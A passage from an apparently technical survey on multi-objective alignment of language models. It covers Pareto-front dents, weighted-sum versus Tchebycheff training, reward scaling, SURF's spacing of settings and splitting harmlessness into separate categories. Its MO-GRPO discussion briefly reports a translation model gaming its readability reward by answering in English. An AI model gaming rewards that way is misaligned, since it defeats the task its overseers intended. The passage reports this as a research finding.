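Most of the methods in the last two sections train on weighted sums, so if the front had a dent, their settings couldn't reach some good balances. Several papers on language models give this as a reason to abandon weighted sums, but the measured evidence for dents in language models' fronts is weak. The clear examples come from small decision problems. The fronts that researchers have plotted for language models either look convex or have gaps that poor training explains better.

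### A known dent

In Deep Sea Treasure, a standard test problem, a submarine travels to one of several treasures and loses a point for every step. More valuable treasures lie further away. The shortest route to each treasure is easy to work out, so the true front is known. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (Shah and Jeewa, 2025) used a version in which the whole front curves inwards.

Suppose the treasures are worth 1, 3 and 10 points and lie 1, 5 and 9 steps away. Neither of the other treasures dominates the middle one. But the other two average 5.5 points and 5 steps, which is more points for the same distance, so the middle one never has the highest weighted sum. As in the three-answer example, choosing at random between the outer two removes the dent.

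Shah and Jeewa trained a simple learning program with a weighted sum and with the Tchebycheff rule, using 11 pairs of weights and 10 random seeds for each. They also tested Pareto Q-learning, which keeps many non-dominated plans at once and needs no weights. All three methods reached similar hypervolumes, even though the weighted sum cannot select anything inside the dent.

Hypervolume is bad at detecting dents. With the reference point that Shah and Jeewa used (no treasure and 50 steps), the near and far treasures in the three-treasure example cover an area of 418. Adding the middle treasure raises it to 426, so missing the whole dent lowers the hypervolume by less than 2%. Shah and Jeewa also found that both rules often lost solutions they had discovered and favoured certain regions of the front. So even the Tchebycheff rule, which can select points in a dent, may not find them in training.

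### Panacea's fronts

Zhong and colleagues plotted average helpfulness and harmlessness rewards for Panacea at 11 settings. They repeated the training on Llama 2 7B with three seeds and report a smooth, convex front each time. None of their four numerical metrics measures curvature, so the evidence for convexity is the shape of the plots. A deep dent would probably be visible with 11 points, but a shallow one might not be.

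Zhong and colleagues also trained Panacea with the Tchebycheff rule, which is the most direct test of whether a language model's front has a dent. They used DPO because its loss can't fall below zero, which gives a natural ideal point. Reward models have no such limit, and they considered the rule less suitable for reinforcement learning. The table gives the hypervolume and the sparsity, which is the average squared gap between neighbouring points (a lower value means the points are closer together).

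| Starting model | Hypervolume: weighted sum | Hypervolume: Tchebycheff | Sparsity: weighted sum | Sparsity: Tchebycheff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | **0.322** | 0.317 | **0.30** | 0.95 |
| Llama 2 7B | **0.337** | 0.334 | **0.36** | 0.53 |

If the front had a large dent, the Tchebycheff rule should have found balances that the weighted sum missed. Instead, the weighted sum did slightly better on both models, with hypervolumes 1.6% and 0.9% higher. But Zhong and colleagues list a single seed for these runs and give no spread. The results show no sign of a dent, but they can't rule out a small one or establish that weighted sums work better.

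The hypervolumes are also calculated from accuracy on labelled pairs of responses, whereas the models were trained on the DPO loss. A model gets a pair right if training raised the log-probability of the preferred response more than that of the other. The loss depends on how much more, so a model could improve its loss without any change in accuracy.

The comparison also doesn't cover dents among the possible answers to a single request. Zhong and colleagues applied the Tchebycheff rule to each objective's average loss over the dataset, so the rule didn't favor a cautious answer over a mixture of refusals and full compliance. OpenAI's multiplied reward for GPT-5 is calculated separately for each response, but it has no weight to vary, so it produces one policy and no front.

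### Dynamic reward weighting

In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) make the strongest claim that language models have dented fronts. (This is not the Lu who wrote the convexity proof.) They argue that fixed weights provably miss parts of a non-convex front, and that training creates a "highly non-linear and non-convex" relation between a model's parameters and its scores. The first point is correct, but the second does not imply a dent, because the set of achievable scores can be convex even if the scores depend on the parameters in complicated ways.

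In their experiments, they trained Qwen3-8B to solve mathematics problems accurately, briefly and clearly. A response counted as clear if it had explicit steps marked by words such as "first" and "second". They compared three fixed weightings with two methods that adjust the reward during training. Each front consists of the best checkpoints (versions of the model saved during training), so it doesn't show what happens as an operator moves a setting.

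One method adjusts each objective's weight using the gradients, the directions in which the objectives push the model's parameters. An objective gains weight if its push is strong or also helps the other objectives. The table shows results averaged over the checkpoints on each front, using GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

| Weighting | Accuracy | Length in tokens | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
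| Fixed, half on accuracy | **0.836** | 831 | 0.948 |
| Fixed, equal | 0.830 | 861 | 0.960 |
| Fixed, mostly on brevity and clarity | 0.835 | 842 | 0.950 |
| Changing, based on gradients | **0.836** | **650** | **0.980** |

The changing weights matched or beat every fixed weighting on all three measures. A dent in the front can't explain this, because a policy that dominates another also has a higher weighted sum at any positive weights. So if the fixed-weight runs ended at dominated policies, they had not maximized their weighted sums, and more or better training with the same weights could have improved them.

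Another result in the paper supports this explanation. In separate runs with a constant learning rate, the fixed weighting that favoured brevity and clarity reached an accuracy of 0.837, a length of 650 tokens and a clarity of 0.970. This is almost the same as the result for changing weights, so a fixed weighted sum could reach that balance.

The second method multiplies the weighted reward by a number between 0.5 and 2, which is higher when the latest checkpoint has expanded the front. This doesn't change the ratio of the weights, so it can't make the weighted sum favour a point in a dent. Standard GRPO also divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group of responses, which would cancel the multiplier. In that case, any difference between this method and a fixed weighting would be due to chance. With half the weight on accuracy, accuracy was 0.850 with the method and 0.832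 with the fixed weighting, and length was 619 tokens rather than 701, so chance may have a large effect. With another algorithm, REINFORCE, identical runs at a constant learning rate varied so much that Lu, Wang and colleagues ran each one three times and reported only the fastest to converge.

They also tried two models, Ministral-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for which shorter responses consistently meant lower accuracy. Their methods improved these models only slightly. If the methods worked by reaching points in the dents, one would expect them to help most where the objectives really conflict.

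### A dent in the training data

Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) also argue against weighted sums in *ParetoHqD*. They do show a dent, but in a set of training responses that they selected to have one. They began with Bai and colleagues' dialogue data and scored every response for helpfulness and harmlessness. For each of 11 preferences, they fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama 2 7B on 100 high-scoring responses, chosen for being closest to a line that starts at the ideal point and runs in a direction set by the preference. For comparison, they trained other copies on the 100 responses with the highest weighted sums.

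The original data had a convex front. In a subset built to have an inward curve, the weighted sum selected no responses from the curved region. This confirms the geometry but provides little evidence about language models, because the points are scores of individual responses to different prompts, and a model never has to choose between an answer to one person's question and an answer to someone else's.

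Models trained on the weighted-sum selections also left gaps in their fronts when the data was convex, so a dent can't have caused those gaps. Gu and colleagues give a better explanation. At equal weights, a response that scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for harmlessness ties with one that scores 0.1 and 0.9, so responses showing opposite behaviour can end up in the same training set. The selections for different preferences also overlap a lot, which makes the resulting models similar.

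In the main comparison, ParetoHqD reached a hypervolume of 0.753, compared with 0.378 for separate reinforcement learning runs on weighted sums. Gu and colleagues blame weighted sums for the other methods' narrow fronts. But 35% of the responses from those reinforcement learning runs had collapsed, which means they repeated a phrase more than three times or had fewer than five words. Models that collapse this often are probably far from the true front, so their scores are weak evidence of its shape.

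The collapse seems to have little to do with weighted sums in general. The collapse rate was 35.7% after ordinary fine-tuning on the whole dataset, 6.7% after training on 100 responses selected by weighted sum, and 6.1% after training on 100 selected by distance from the line, so nearly all of the improvement came from using a small set of good examples.

### When the training algorithm removes the middle

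Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026) warn in *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that non-linear rules can make training unstable when objectives conflict. However, the failure they document happens with ordinary weighted sums and comes from proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that developers often use for RLHF.

PPO gives each action an advantage, which measures how much better the action turned out than expected. It raises the probability of actions with positive advantages and lowers the others, but limits each change through a method called clipping. For example, once an action's probability has risen by more than 20%, a positive advantage no longer raises it.

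Suppose an action has an advantage of +1 on one objective and −0.9 on another. With equal weights, the combined advantage is +0.05. If the action's probability has already risen by more than 20%, PPO clips the update, so the model learns nothing from the action. If PPO instead clips each objective separately, it removes the +1 term but keeps the −0.9 term, which is −0.45 after weighting and makes the action less likely.

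Ambadkar and colleagues tested weighting the advantages before and after clipping on a simulated humanoid robot that had to balance speed against energy use. When they weighted first, the front collapsed to a single point. Clipping first gave a range of points and raised the average hypervolume over five seeds from 1.50 to 3.76 (in units of 100,000). That difference is far larger than the spreads across seeds, which were 0.17 and 0.11. The method also needed a term that rewards different behaviour at different preferences, and without it the front collapsed again.

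Both versions use weighted sums, so a weighted sum can reach the missing balances. The robot's networks had only two hidden layers of 64 units, and the size of the effect may be quite different in a language model. But the same clipping rule is used in language-model training, so an empty middle in a front is a reason to check the training algorithm before attributing the gap to the front's shape.

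### Other sources of false dents

Incomplete training can make a front look dented because models learn some objectives faster than others. Zhong and colleagues plotted Panacea's front at successive stages of training and found that the model learned harmlessness first and helpfulness later. The number of dominated settings fell as training went on, and the front ended up broad and convex. In the mathematics experiments of Lu, Wang and colleagues, a model trained only for brevity reached its best result after about 165 steps, while one trained only for clarity needed more than 240, so stopping both at 200 would have left the clarity model unfinished.

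Averaging two models' parameters can also produce a dented curve. As the two-layer example in the section on combining models showed, averaging can weaken what both models learned, so a merged model can score worse than a random choice between the two originals. A sag in the middle of the curve shows a problem with averaging, because the merged models there were never trained for that balance of helpfulness and harmlessness.

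As an earlier section showed, always giving the most likely response brings back dents that a random choice would fill. The same can happen when a program always picks the most likely token. A product that works this way really does have such a dent, but the same model with random sampling does not.

A plot can also show a different score from the one used in training. If the plot counts the responses that score at least 0.8 for each objective, a model that always scores 0.7 on both gets zero on both. It would appear deep inside a dent even if 0.7 were an excellent average on both objectives.

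The KL penalty causes a less obvious mismatch, because researchers train with the penalty but usually plot the rewards without it. Take the three-answer example again, with β = 0.1 and a starting model that gives the cautious answer 90% of the time and each extreme 5%. The best policies for three settings, and a coin flip between the two outer ones, have these average scores:

| Policy | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
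|---|---|---|
| *w* = 0 | 0.02 | 0.97 |
| *w* = 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| *w* = 1 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| Coin flip between *w* = 0 and *w* = 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Training produced exactly the policy it should have, and the apparent dent comes from leaving the KL penalty out of the plot. The coin flip beats the middle policy by about 0.07 on both scores, but it also moves much further from the starting model. After subtracting the penalty, the middle policy's weighted reward is 0.42 and the coin flip's is 0.29.

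### Testing a dent with two settings

Anyone with access to a model's settings can check whether one of them is dominated by a mixture of two others. For each request, the tester chooses at random between a setting on either side of the suspected dent, using setting A with probability *p* and setting B otherwise. The mixture's expected scores are

*p* × (A's average scores) + (1 − *p*) × (B's average scores)

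If some value of *p* gives higher averages on both objectives than the setting in between, the mixture dominates that setting. The tester doesn't need to generate new responses, because the formula uses averages already available. The mixture is also easy to use in practice with a preference-conditioned model, which only needs a different input for each request.

The test also works on published results. Three settings in Shi and colleagues' decoding experiment gave humour a weight of 0.2. Their average scores for helpfulness and harmlessness were (−0.40, 1.16), (0.23, 0.48) and (0.99, −0.26). Using the first setting for 54% of requests and the third for 46% gives (0.24, 0.51), which is better than the middle setting on both. The weighted totals imply that the mixture also scores about 0.2 higher on humour, so on the published averages it beats the middle setting on all three measures. For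 the parameter soups at the same weights, no mixture of the outer two settings beats the middle one on both helpfulness and harmlessness.

However, a gap of 0.01 in helpfulness and 0.03 in harmlessness is too small to establish a dent. To measure the noise, a tester can run all three settings on the same prompts and subtract the mixture's expected score from the middle setting's score on each prompt. If these differences have a standard deviation of 1, 2,000 prompts give a standard error of about 0.022, and a gap of 0.03 could easily be chance. The tester should choose *p* on a separate set of prompts, since picking the best value after seeing the results favours the mixture. To support a claim about a training method, the tester also needs to train with several seeds, because adding prompts doesn't reduce the variation between training runs.

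Even a clear result doesn't show why the middle setting is dominated. The cause could be any of those above, including a KL penalty that works as intended. And if no mixture of A and B beats the middle setting, some other policy still might.

The test also assumes that only average scores matter. As the pyrotechnics example showed, a cautious policy can score lower than a mixture on both averages and still be the right one to use. An operator who cares about each response should combine its helpfulness and harmlessness scores before averaging, then compare policies on that average.

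## Does an even change in the setting give an even change in behaviour?

A setting that can reach every good balance can still be hard to use if most of its range barely affects behaviour and a narrow stretch takes the model from refusing almost everything to answering almost everything. In slides for an MIT course, de Weck and Willcox list this unevenness as the first drawback of weighted sums, and add that in real applications the solutions often fall in only some parts of the front.

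### Two answers and one weight

Take the three-answer example without the cautious answer, so that a model can only refuse (0 for helpfulness, 1 for harmlessness) or comply (1 and 0). If the starting model does each half the time, the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives

chance of complying = 1 / (1 + e^(−(2*w* − 1)/β))

| *w* | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
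| β = 0.1 | 0% | 2% | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% | 100% |
| β = 1 | 27% | 40% | 45% | 50% | 55% | 60% | 73% |

With β = 0.1, compliance rises from 10% to 90% as *w* goes from 0.39 to 0.61, and a user who moved the setting from 0.7 to 1 would hardly notice a difference. With β = 1, compliance rises almost evenly with *w*, but only from 27% to 73%. So a weaker penalty widens the range of behaviour and makes the change more abrupt.

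The result also depends on the starting model. If that model complied 90% of the time, the weight that produces an even split at β = 0.1 would fall from *w* = 0.5 to 0.39. At β = 1, no weight would produce an even split, because the model would still comply 77% of the time at *w* = 0.

When compliance is averaged over different requests, the flat stretch can fall in the middle. Suppose that for half of all requests, complying raises helpfulness by 1 point and lowers harmlessness by 0.25 points, and for the other half it raises helpfulness by 0.25 and lowers harmlessness by 1. At β = 0.1, moving *w* from 0.1 to 0.3 raises average compliance from 11% to 39%, as the model starts to answer the first kind of request. Moving it from 0.4 to 0.6 raises average compliance only from 47% to 53%.

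### What a weight of 0.5 means

Doubling every harmlessness score in the two-answer example gives a refusal a score of 2. The answers don't change, but the weighted rewards are now equal when *w* = 2(1 − *w*), which gives *w* = 2/3 instead of 1/2. At β = 0.1, a model trained at *w* = 0.5 would comply less than 1% of the time instead of 50%. The effect of a weight of 0.5 therefore depends on how the reward models scale their scores.

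Helpfulness and harmlessness scores can easily end up on different scales. If raters agree more about harmlessness than helpfulness, the harmlessness scores spread further apart and count for more at the same weight.

In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) examined standard GRPO, which adds up each response's rewards and rescales only the totals within each group of responses. They proved that the reward with the larger spread has the most influence on the training signal. For two uncorrelated rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the signal has a correlation of 0.20 with the first and 0.98 with the second. In one test, they rewarded a small Llama model for accurate and readable translations from English into Japanese. The readability reward had the larger spread, and in one example the model scored 0.99 for readability by answering in English instead of Japanese.

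They fix this by rescaling each reward separately within the group, as LambdaMix does, so that doubling the harmlessness scores has no effect. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes GOPO, a method that goes further and replaces scores with ranks, on the grounds that only the scores' order is reliable.

However, rescaling within each group also removes real differences between requests. In the example with two kinds of request, the helpfulness gained by complying is large relative to the harmlessness lost on one kind, and small on the other. After rescaling, the gain and the loss are the same size on every request. Leaving the KL penalty aside, the model would learn to refuse every request when *w* is below 0.5 and comply with every request when it is above 0.5. Dividing each reward by one fixed number for the whole dataset would put the rewards on a common scale and keep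 the differences between requests.

Changing a weight can also have little effect because one objective is much easier to learn than the other. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on mathematics, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. At equal weights, training cut the share of over-long responses to AIME competition problems from 85.6% to 2.1% with standard GRPO, and to 0.2% when each reward was rescaled separately. Lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 moved these figures by at most 1.3 percentage points. Over-long responses became clearly more common only at 0.25. When the researchers gave the length reward only to correct answers, the share rose steadily as the weight fell.

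### Spacing the settings along the front

Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026), in *SURF*, compare the weight to a dial that drags a point along the front at an uneven speed. They correct for this by changing which weights they use. If R₁(*w*) and R₂(*w*) are the average scores of the best policy at weight *w*, the speed along the front is

*v*(*w*) = √( (dR₁/d*w*)² + (dR₂/d*w*)² )

Adding up the speed from 0 to *w* gives the length of front covered, *s*(*w*). Dividing by the total length gives the fraction covered, Φ(*w*) = *s*(*w*)/*s*(1). The inverse of this function gives the weight, Φ⁻¹(*t*), that reaches a point a fraction *t* of the way along.

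In the original two-answer example the front is a straight line, and at β = 0.1 the fraction covered is almost exactly the chance of complying. The speed is about 14 times as high at *w* = 0.5 as at *w* = 0.7. Inverting the formula for compliance gives

*w* = 1/2 + (β/2) · log( *t* / (1 − *t*) )

For *t* = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the weights are 0.39, 0.46, 0.50, 0.54 and 0.61. An operator could set *t* and leave the software to look up *w*, so an uneven response is no reason to add a second number. (Jiang and colleagues subtract the KL penalty from both objectives before measuring the speed, which in this example raises it by at most 41%.)

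The theory rests on three assumptions. First, the problem must have an equivalent form in which every objective is strongly convex, so that each weight has exactly one best policy. For KL-penalised decision processes, occupancy measures provide that form if the policy visits every situation often enough. Second, the same constraints must bind at every weight, so that the best policy changes smoothly. Third, the objectives must conflict everywhere along the front, because otherwise the speed could fall to zero and Φ would have no inverse.

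In trained language models, an even change in the setting may not give an even change in behaviour. *A Tale of Two Problems* (2026) reports that two weighted-sum algorithms responded highly irregularly to changes in the preference vector on a language-model alignment task.

#### The algorithm

Nobody knows Φ in advance for a language model, so SURF estimates it during training:

1. Start with evenly spaced weights and train a model a little at each one.
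2. Measure each model's scores and add up the straight-line distances between neighbouring points.
3. Fit a smooth rising curve through these totals to estimate Φ, and blend it with the previous estimate.
4. Use the new estimate to choose more evenly spaced points, continue training each model at its new weight, and repeat from step 2.

One update already helps a lot in the two-answer example. The table uses exact policies, straight lines in place of the smooth curve, and no blending.

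| | Weights | Chance of complying |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced weights | 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 | 0%, 0.2%, 12%, 88%, 99.8%, 100% |
| After one update | 0, 0.42, 0.47, 0.53, 0.58, 1 | 0%, 17%, 37%, 63%, 83%, 100% |

Jiang and colleagues prove that, under the three assumptions, the error in Φ shrinks to a floor proportional to 1/*N*², where *N* is the number of gaps between points. Doubling the number of gaps therefore cuts the remaining error to about a quarter.

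#### The experiments

They measured evenness in two ways. Spacing variation is the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their mean, and the gap ratio is the largest gap divided by the smallest. Perfectly even spacing would have a spacing variation of 0 and a gap ratio of 1.

| Task | Variation: even weights | Variation: SURF | Gap ratio: even weights | Gap ratio: SURF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
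| Deep Sea Treasure | 1.09 | 0.08 | 17.16 | 1.45 |
| Fishing or gathering wood | 0.19 | 0.03 | 1.75 | 1.12 |
| Driving a weak car uphill | 0.73 | 0.44 | 74.96 | 3.75 |
| Summarising Reddit posts | 0.65 | 0.30 | 5.89 | 2.93 |

In Deep Sea Treasure, evenly spaced weights produced many nearly identical policies, and SURF roughly doubled the hypervolume. A soup of the two extreme policies had better spacing still, with a gap ratio of 1.04. But its points were not on the front, so even spacing is only useful alongside good scores.

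Only the summarization task used a language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters. The objectives were summary quality and faithfulness to the post. Jiang and colleagues trained adapters at six weights with PPO, starting from a shared model trained at equal weights. Each adapter had 12 passes of training under either method. SURF kept the two end weights fixed and moved the four between them. The hypervolume rose slightly, from 3.76 to 4.03.

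This evidence is encouraging but weak. The gap ratio of 2.93 has a large standard deviation (5.35) because Jiang and colleagues estimated it on batches of only 64 prompts, where one very short gap can change it greatly. The drop in spacing variation is more reliable. But the spread in both measures comes from repeated evaluation, so it does not show how much the results would vary between training runs. The experiment also did not measure harmlessness.

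SURF was built for separately trained models, but its correction should take less compute for a preference-conditioned model. A developer could test the finished model at a dozen settings, estimate Φ and relabel the setting without further training. This would not fix reversals like those in some LambdaMix runs, because the length of the front increases even when a score moves the wrong way. Noise in the scores also inflates the measured length.

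#### Even in what units?

SURF does not remove the dependence on reward scale. Suppose straight lines join the made-up policies A, B, C and D from the earlier table. The halfway point along this front scores about 6.7 for helpfulness and 6.9 for harmlessness. If the harmlessness scores were doubled before measuring distance along the front, it would move to about 7.3 and 6.1 in the original units.

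Users may not want equal lengths. If most people prefer fairly cautious models, a product might offer finer control in that range. *SURFACE*, a follow-up by Jiang, Sattigeri and Chen (2026), lets the developer specify how densely to cover each part of the front. It also handles three or more objectives by measuring areas or volumes instead of lengths. The number of points needed rises quickly with more objectives. Cutting the error floor to a quarter takes twice as many points with two objectives, four times as many with three, and 32 times as many with six.

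### Priorities and targets

The setting can be a weight, which determines how much one objective counts against another, or a target, such as a minimum average harmlessness score. In the two-answer example, a minimum of 0.7 allows the model to comply 30% of the time, and each reduction of 0.1 allows another 10 percentage points. Behaviour in this example therefore changes evenly with the target, and the training program finds the weight needed to meet it.

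Setting a weight requires knowing only the relative scale of the rewards, but setting a target also requires knowing where each scale starts. Scores learned from comparisons have no natural zero. For example, adding 5 points to every harmlessness score doesn't change how a weighted sum ranks the answers, but every answer would then pass a minimum of 0.7.

The developer must also know which scores the model can reach. If the minimum is too high, no policy meets it. A pair of target scores, as in Rewards-in-Context, may lie beyond the front and be unreachable, or it may lie inside the front, so that a model that meets it gives a worse answer than it could.

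Gu and colleagues state a preference as a direction from the ideal point, so the developer needs a value for the highest possible score on each objective. On the front from A to D, a preference for equal shortfalls from an ideal of (10, 10) leads to the point (6.8, 6.8). If the developer set the highest helpfulness score at 12 instead, the same preference would lead to (7.6, 5.6). One unusual response could shift the estimate this much if it is taken from the best score in a dataset. The Tchebycheff weights in SURFACE depend on an ideal point in the same way.

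Das and Dennis published a method in 1998 that avoids part of this problem. It spaces points evenly along the straight line between the two ends of the front, then searches outwards from each point until it reaches the front. They proved that the relative scales of the objectives do not affect the method, and that evenly spaced parameters give evenly distributed points. The developer first has to find the two ends, and each search adds a constraint to the training problem.

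## How many separate objectives are there?

Most of the experiments so far scored only helpfulness and harmlessness, so one well-chosen number could specify any balance between them. But harmlessness covers leaked addresses, bomb recipes and racist jokes, and two customers may want to relax different parts of it. If those parts are separate objectives, one number can't specify every balance among them.

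### One fewer than the number of objectives

With *M* objectives, *M* − 1 numbers identify any point on the front, because two points that match on all but one objective must also match on the last. When the objectives conflict, the front generally has *M* − 1 dimensions, which makes it a curve for two objectives and a surface for three. A single setting that changes smoothly traces one curve, which can cover the whole front when there are two objectives but misses nearly all of it when there are three.

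The count of *M* − 1 applies to settings that change behaviour smoothly and in a consistent direction. Without that requirement, one number can label any finite list of combinations. For example, weights that move in steps of 0.1 give 66 combinations for three objectives, which a product could number from 1 to 66. But raising the number would sometimes favour one objective and sometimes another, so users couldn't predict the effect.

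The front has fewer dimensions when objectives overlap or don't conflict. Two scores that always rise and fall together count as one objective, and an objective that can be satisfied without lowering any other score adds no dimension. In Lee and Cho's summarization task, for example, the two scores were almost unrelated and there was little trade-off to control.

### Two harms under one weight

Suppose half of the borderline requests an assistant gets are for personal information, such as where a named person lives, and half are for violent detail, such as how a particular weapon wounds. The assistant can only comply or refuse. Complying scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety on that kind of harm, and refusing scores 0 and 1.

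A policy is then defined by the share *p* of privacy requests and the share *q* of violence requests it complies with. Its average helpfulness is (*p* + *q*)/2, its privacy safety is 1 − *p*, and its violence safety is 1 − *q*. No policy dominates another, because a more helpful policy must comply more often with at least one kind of request, which makes it less safe on that kind. Every pair of *p* and *q* is therefore on the front, so the front has two dimensions.

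In this example, a model that refuses everything is perfectly safe on both privacy and violence, so the two don't conflict with each other. Each conflicts separately with helpfulness, which is enough to make the front two-dimensional.

A newsroom might want *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.1, because reporters need to find people. A writing tool for crime novelists might want the reverse. If the starting model complies half the time, training with a KL penalty gives

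chance of complying = 1 / (1 + e^(−(weight on helpfulness − weight on that harm)/β))

If the developer combines both harms into one harmlessness score that weights them equally, *p* equals *q* at every setting. The newsroom can have 90% compliance on both kinds of request or 10% on both, but not 90% on one and 10% on the other. Giving each harm its own weight makes that possible. With β = 0.1, weights of about 0.33 on helpfulness, 0.11 on privacy and 0.55 on violence suit the newsroom, and swapping the last two suits the novelists.

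The developer could instead make violence count for more than privacy within the single harmlessness score. One setting might then suit the newsroom, but *p* would never be lower than *q*, so no setting would suit the novelists.

The newsroom's policy, the novelists' policy and a policy that complies with half of each kind of request all average 0.5 on both helpfulness and overall harmlessness, so a plot of one score against the other would show them as a single point. A setting can therefore reach every point on the two-score front without producing the policy that either customer wants.

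### Ten objectives in one model

Zhong and colleagues tested Panacea with up to ten objectives and compared it with soups of separately trained models. They started from Llama 3 8B Instruct, had it answer ordinary instructions in ten styles, and trained Panacea to imitate the answers. The styles were humorous, philosophical, sycophantic, helpful, concise, creative, formal, expert, pleasant and uplifting.

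| Objectives | Preference vectors tested | Hypervolume: Panacea | Hypervolume: soups | Ratio | Ratio per objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 1.7 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 56 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 2.7 | 1.28 |
| 5 | 126 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 4.1 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 715 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 12 | 1.28 |

Zhong and colleagues emphasise that Panacea's lead grows with the number of objectives and reaches an order of magnitude at ten. Most of that growth is arithmetic. A volume in ten dimensions multiplies ten lengths together, so a lead of 28% on each objective becomes a twelvefold lead in volume. The last column takes the corresponding root of each ratio, and by that rough measure Panacea's lead hardly changes after four objectives. (The figure of 0.01 is also rounded, so the true ratio could be anywhere from about 8 to 25.)

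The average weighted score, where values closer to zero are better, is easier to compare across rows. Panacea's score fell only from −0.42 with three objectives to −0.47 with ten, while the score for soups fell from −0.58 to −0.66. One model can apparently respond to ten weights without getting much worse at each objective.

The test of ten objectives used 715 preference vectors, which covered the possible trade-offs only sparsely. The weights moved in steps of 0.25, so at most four objectives could have a weight above zero at once, which ruled out an equal balance of all ten. Steps of 0.1 would have required 92,378 vectors.

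None of the ten objectives measures harm, and one of them, sycophancy, is usually a fault. The training method also limits what we can conclude about safety from the result. In imitation training, the score for a style is the average log-probability that the model gives to answers in that style. The policy that maximises a weighted sum of these scores is a mixture of the styles in proportion to their weights. With half the weight on humour and half on formality, a perfectly trained model would write a humorous answer half the time and a formal one the other half. If the two styles were refusal and compliance, it would give a useless answer half the time and a dangerous one the other half.

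Zhong and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B for helpfulness, harmlessness and conciseness. With reinforcement learning, Panacea's hypervolume was 17,097, compared with 13,519 for soups, whose results mostly clustered in one corner. With DPO, Panacea's lead was much smaller, at 0.177 to 0.171. However, the third objective was only about the length of the answer, and all the harms still shared one score.

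### How strongly do the two usual scores conflict?

In *Unlocking Decoding-time Controllability*, Fu, Hou and colleagues (2025) measured the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness in answers from Phi-2, a small Microsoft language model. They used Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 (exactly opposite) to 1 (identical). The correlation was −0.51 on prompts from Bai and colleagues' dataset and −0.61 on prompts from a dataset with separate labels for the two qualities.

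With a correlation of −1, the harmlessness ranking would be the reverse of the helpfulness ranking, and a second reward model would add nothing to the first. At −0.5 or −0.6, many answers do well on both scores or badly on both, so the two scores carry different information. The real correlation may be stronger than the measured one, because the reward models agreed with human labels on only 73% to 78% of comparisons, and random scoring errors usually pull a correlation towards zero.

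These correlations also pool answers to different prompts. If a model refuses dangerous requests and answers harmless ones well but a little carelessly, its refusals will score low on helpfulness and high on harmlessness, while its other answers will score high on helpfulness and lower on harmlessness. The pooled correlation would then be negative even if the model had given the best possible answer to every prompt.

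Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed the conflict more directly in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* by training a separate Mistral 7B model for each objective on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF.

| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.33 | 1.78 |
| Helpfulness only | **9.52** | −11.77 |
| Harmlessness only | −7.21 | **13.05** |
| Both, with their method | 7.48 | 7.92 |

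Each model trained on only one objective became much worse at the other, and the one trained only on harmlessness refused most prompts. Neither score can replace the other. But the model trained on both objectives improved on both, so gains on one don't always require losses on the other.

Experiments that score only helpfulness and harmlessness cannot reveal a third objective. To find out whether harmlessness is several objectives, researchers have to score its parts separately.

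### Nineteen kinds of harm

The 19 harm categories in PKU-SafeRLHF include privacy violation, violence, drugs, cybercrime and animal abuse. Ji and colleagues checked how often the labels occurred together and found a correlation of 0.55 between economic crime and white-collar crime. Insults and discrimination also often appeared together, as did privacy violations and cybercrime. Most other pairs had low or negative correlations, which they take as a sign that the categories distinguish different kinds of harm.

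That is a fair conclusion about the topics of the answers, but it doesn't show that an assistant needs 18 or 19 settings. If every answer belonged to exactly one of 19 equally common categories, each pair of categories would have a correlation of −0.06 however the model behaved. The data also lean towards separate topics by design, because language models wrote most of the prompts one category at a time.

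Two categories of harm need separate settings if a model's strictness in one can change without its strictness in the other. A developer could test this by training policies with different weights on the categories and recording how often each policy refuses in every category. If more weight on privacy increased refusals of questions about violence by about as much, one number would be enough for both. If the refusal rates moved separately, each category would need its own number. Refusal rates could move together even for categories that are easy to tell apart, because the model may have learned one general habit of refusing. Neither correlations between labels nor the number of directions that represent harm inside the model can show whether this happens.

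The number of categories is partly a choice, too. Ji and colleagues found that finer categories overlapped more and that annotators applied them inconsistently. The classifier they trained to recognise the categories identified the exact set for an answer 71.3% of the time. A product with 19 separate controls would have to recognise the category before applying the right control, so it would often apply some controls to the wrong requests.

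Severity is another way to divide harm. Ji and colleagues define minor harm as something people recover from without outside help, moderate harm as something that usually breaks the law and needs professional or government intervention, and severe harm as lasting damage to whole groups. An operator might accept minor harms in every category and severe ones in none. A weight on each category can't express that preference unless the harmlessness score already reflects severity.

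Researchers usually merge the categories of harm before training. In *Safe RLHF*, annotators considered 14 kinds of harm and labeled an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. This rule labels all but one of the 16,384 possible combinations of 14 yes-or-no labels "unsafe". *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* describes more than ten kinds of harm in its safety dataset but still scores answers with a single harmlessness model. A setting trained on the merged score can't relax the restriction on one kind of harm by itself, however good the training method is.

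### What preference data can count

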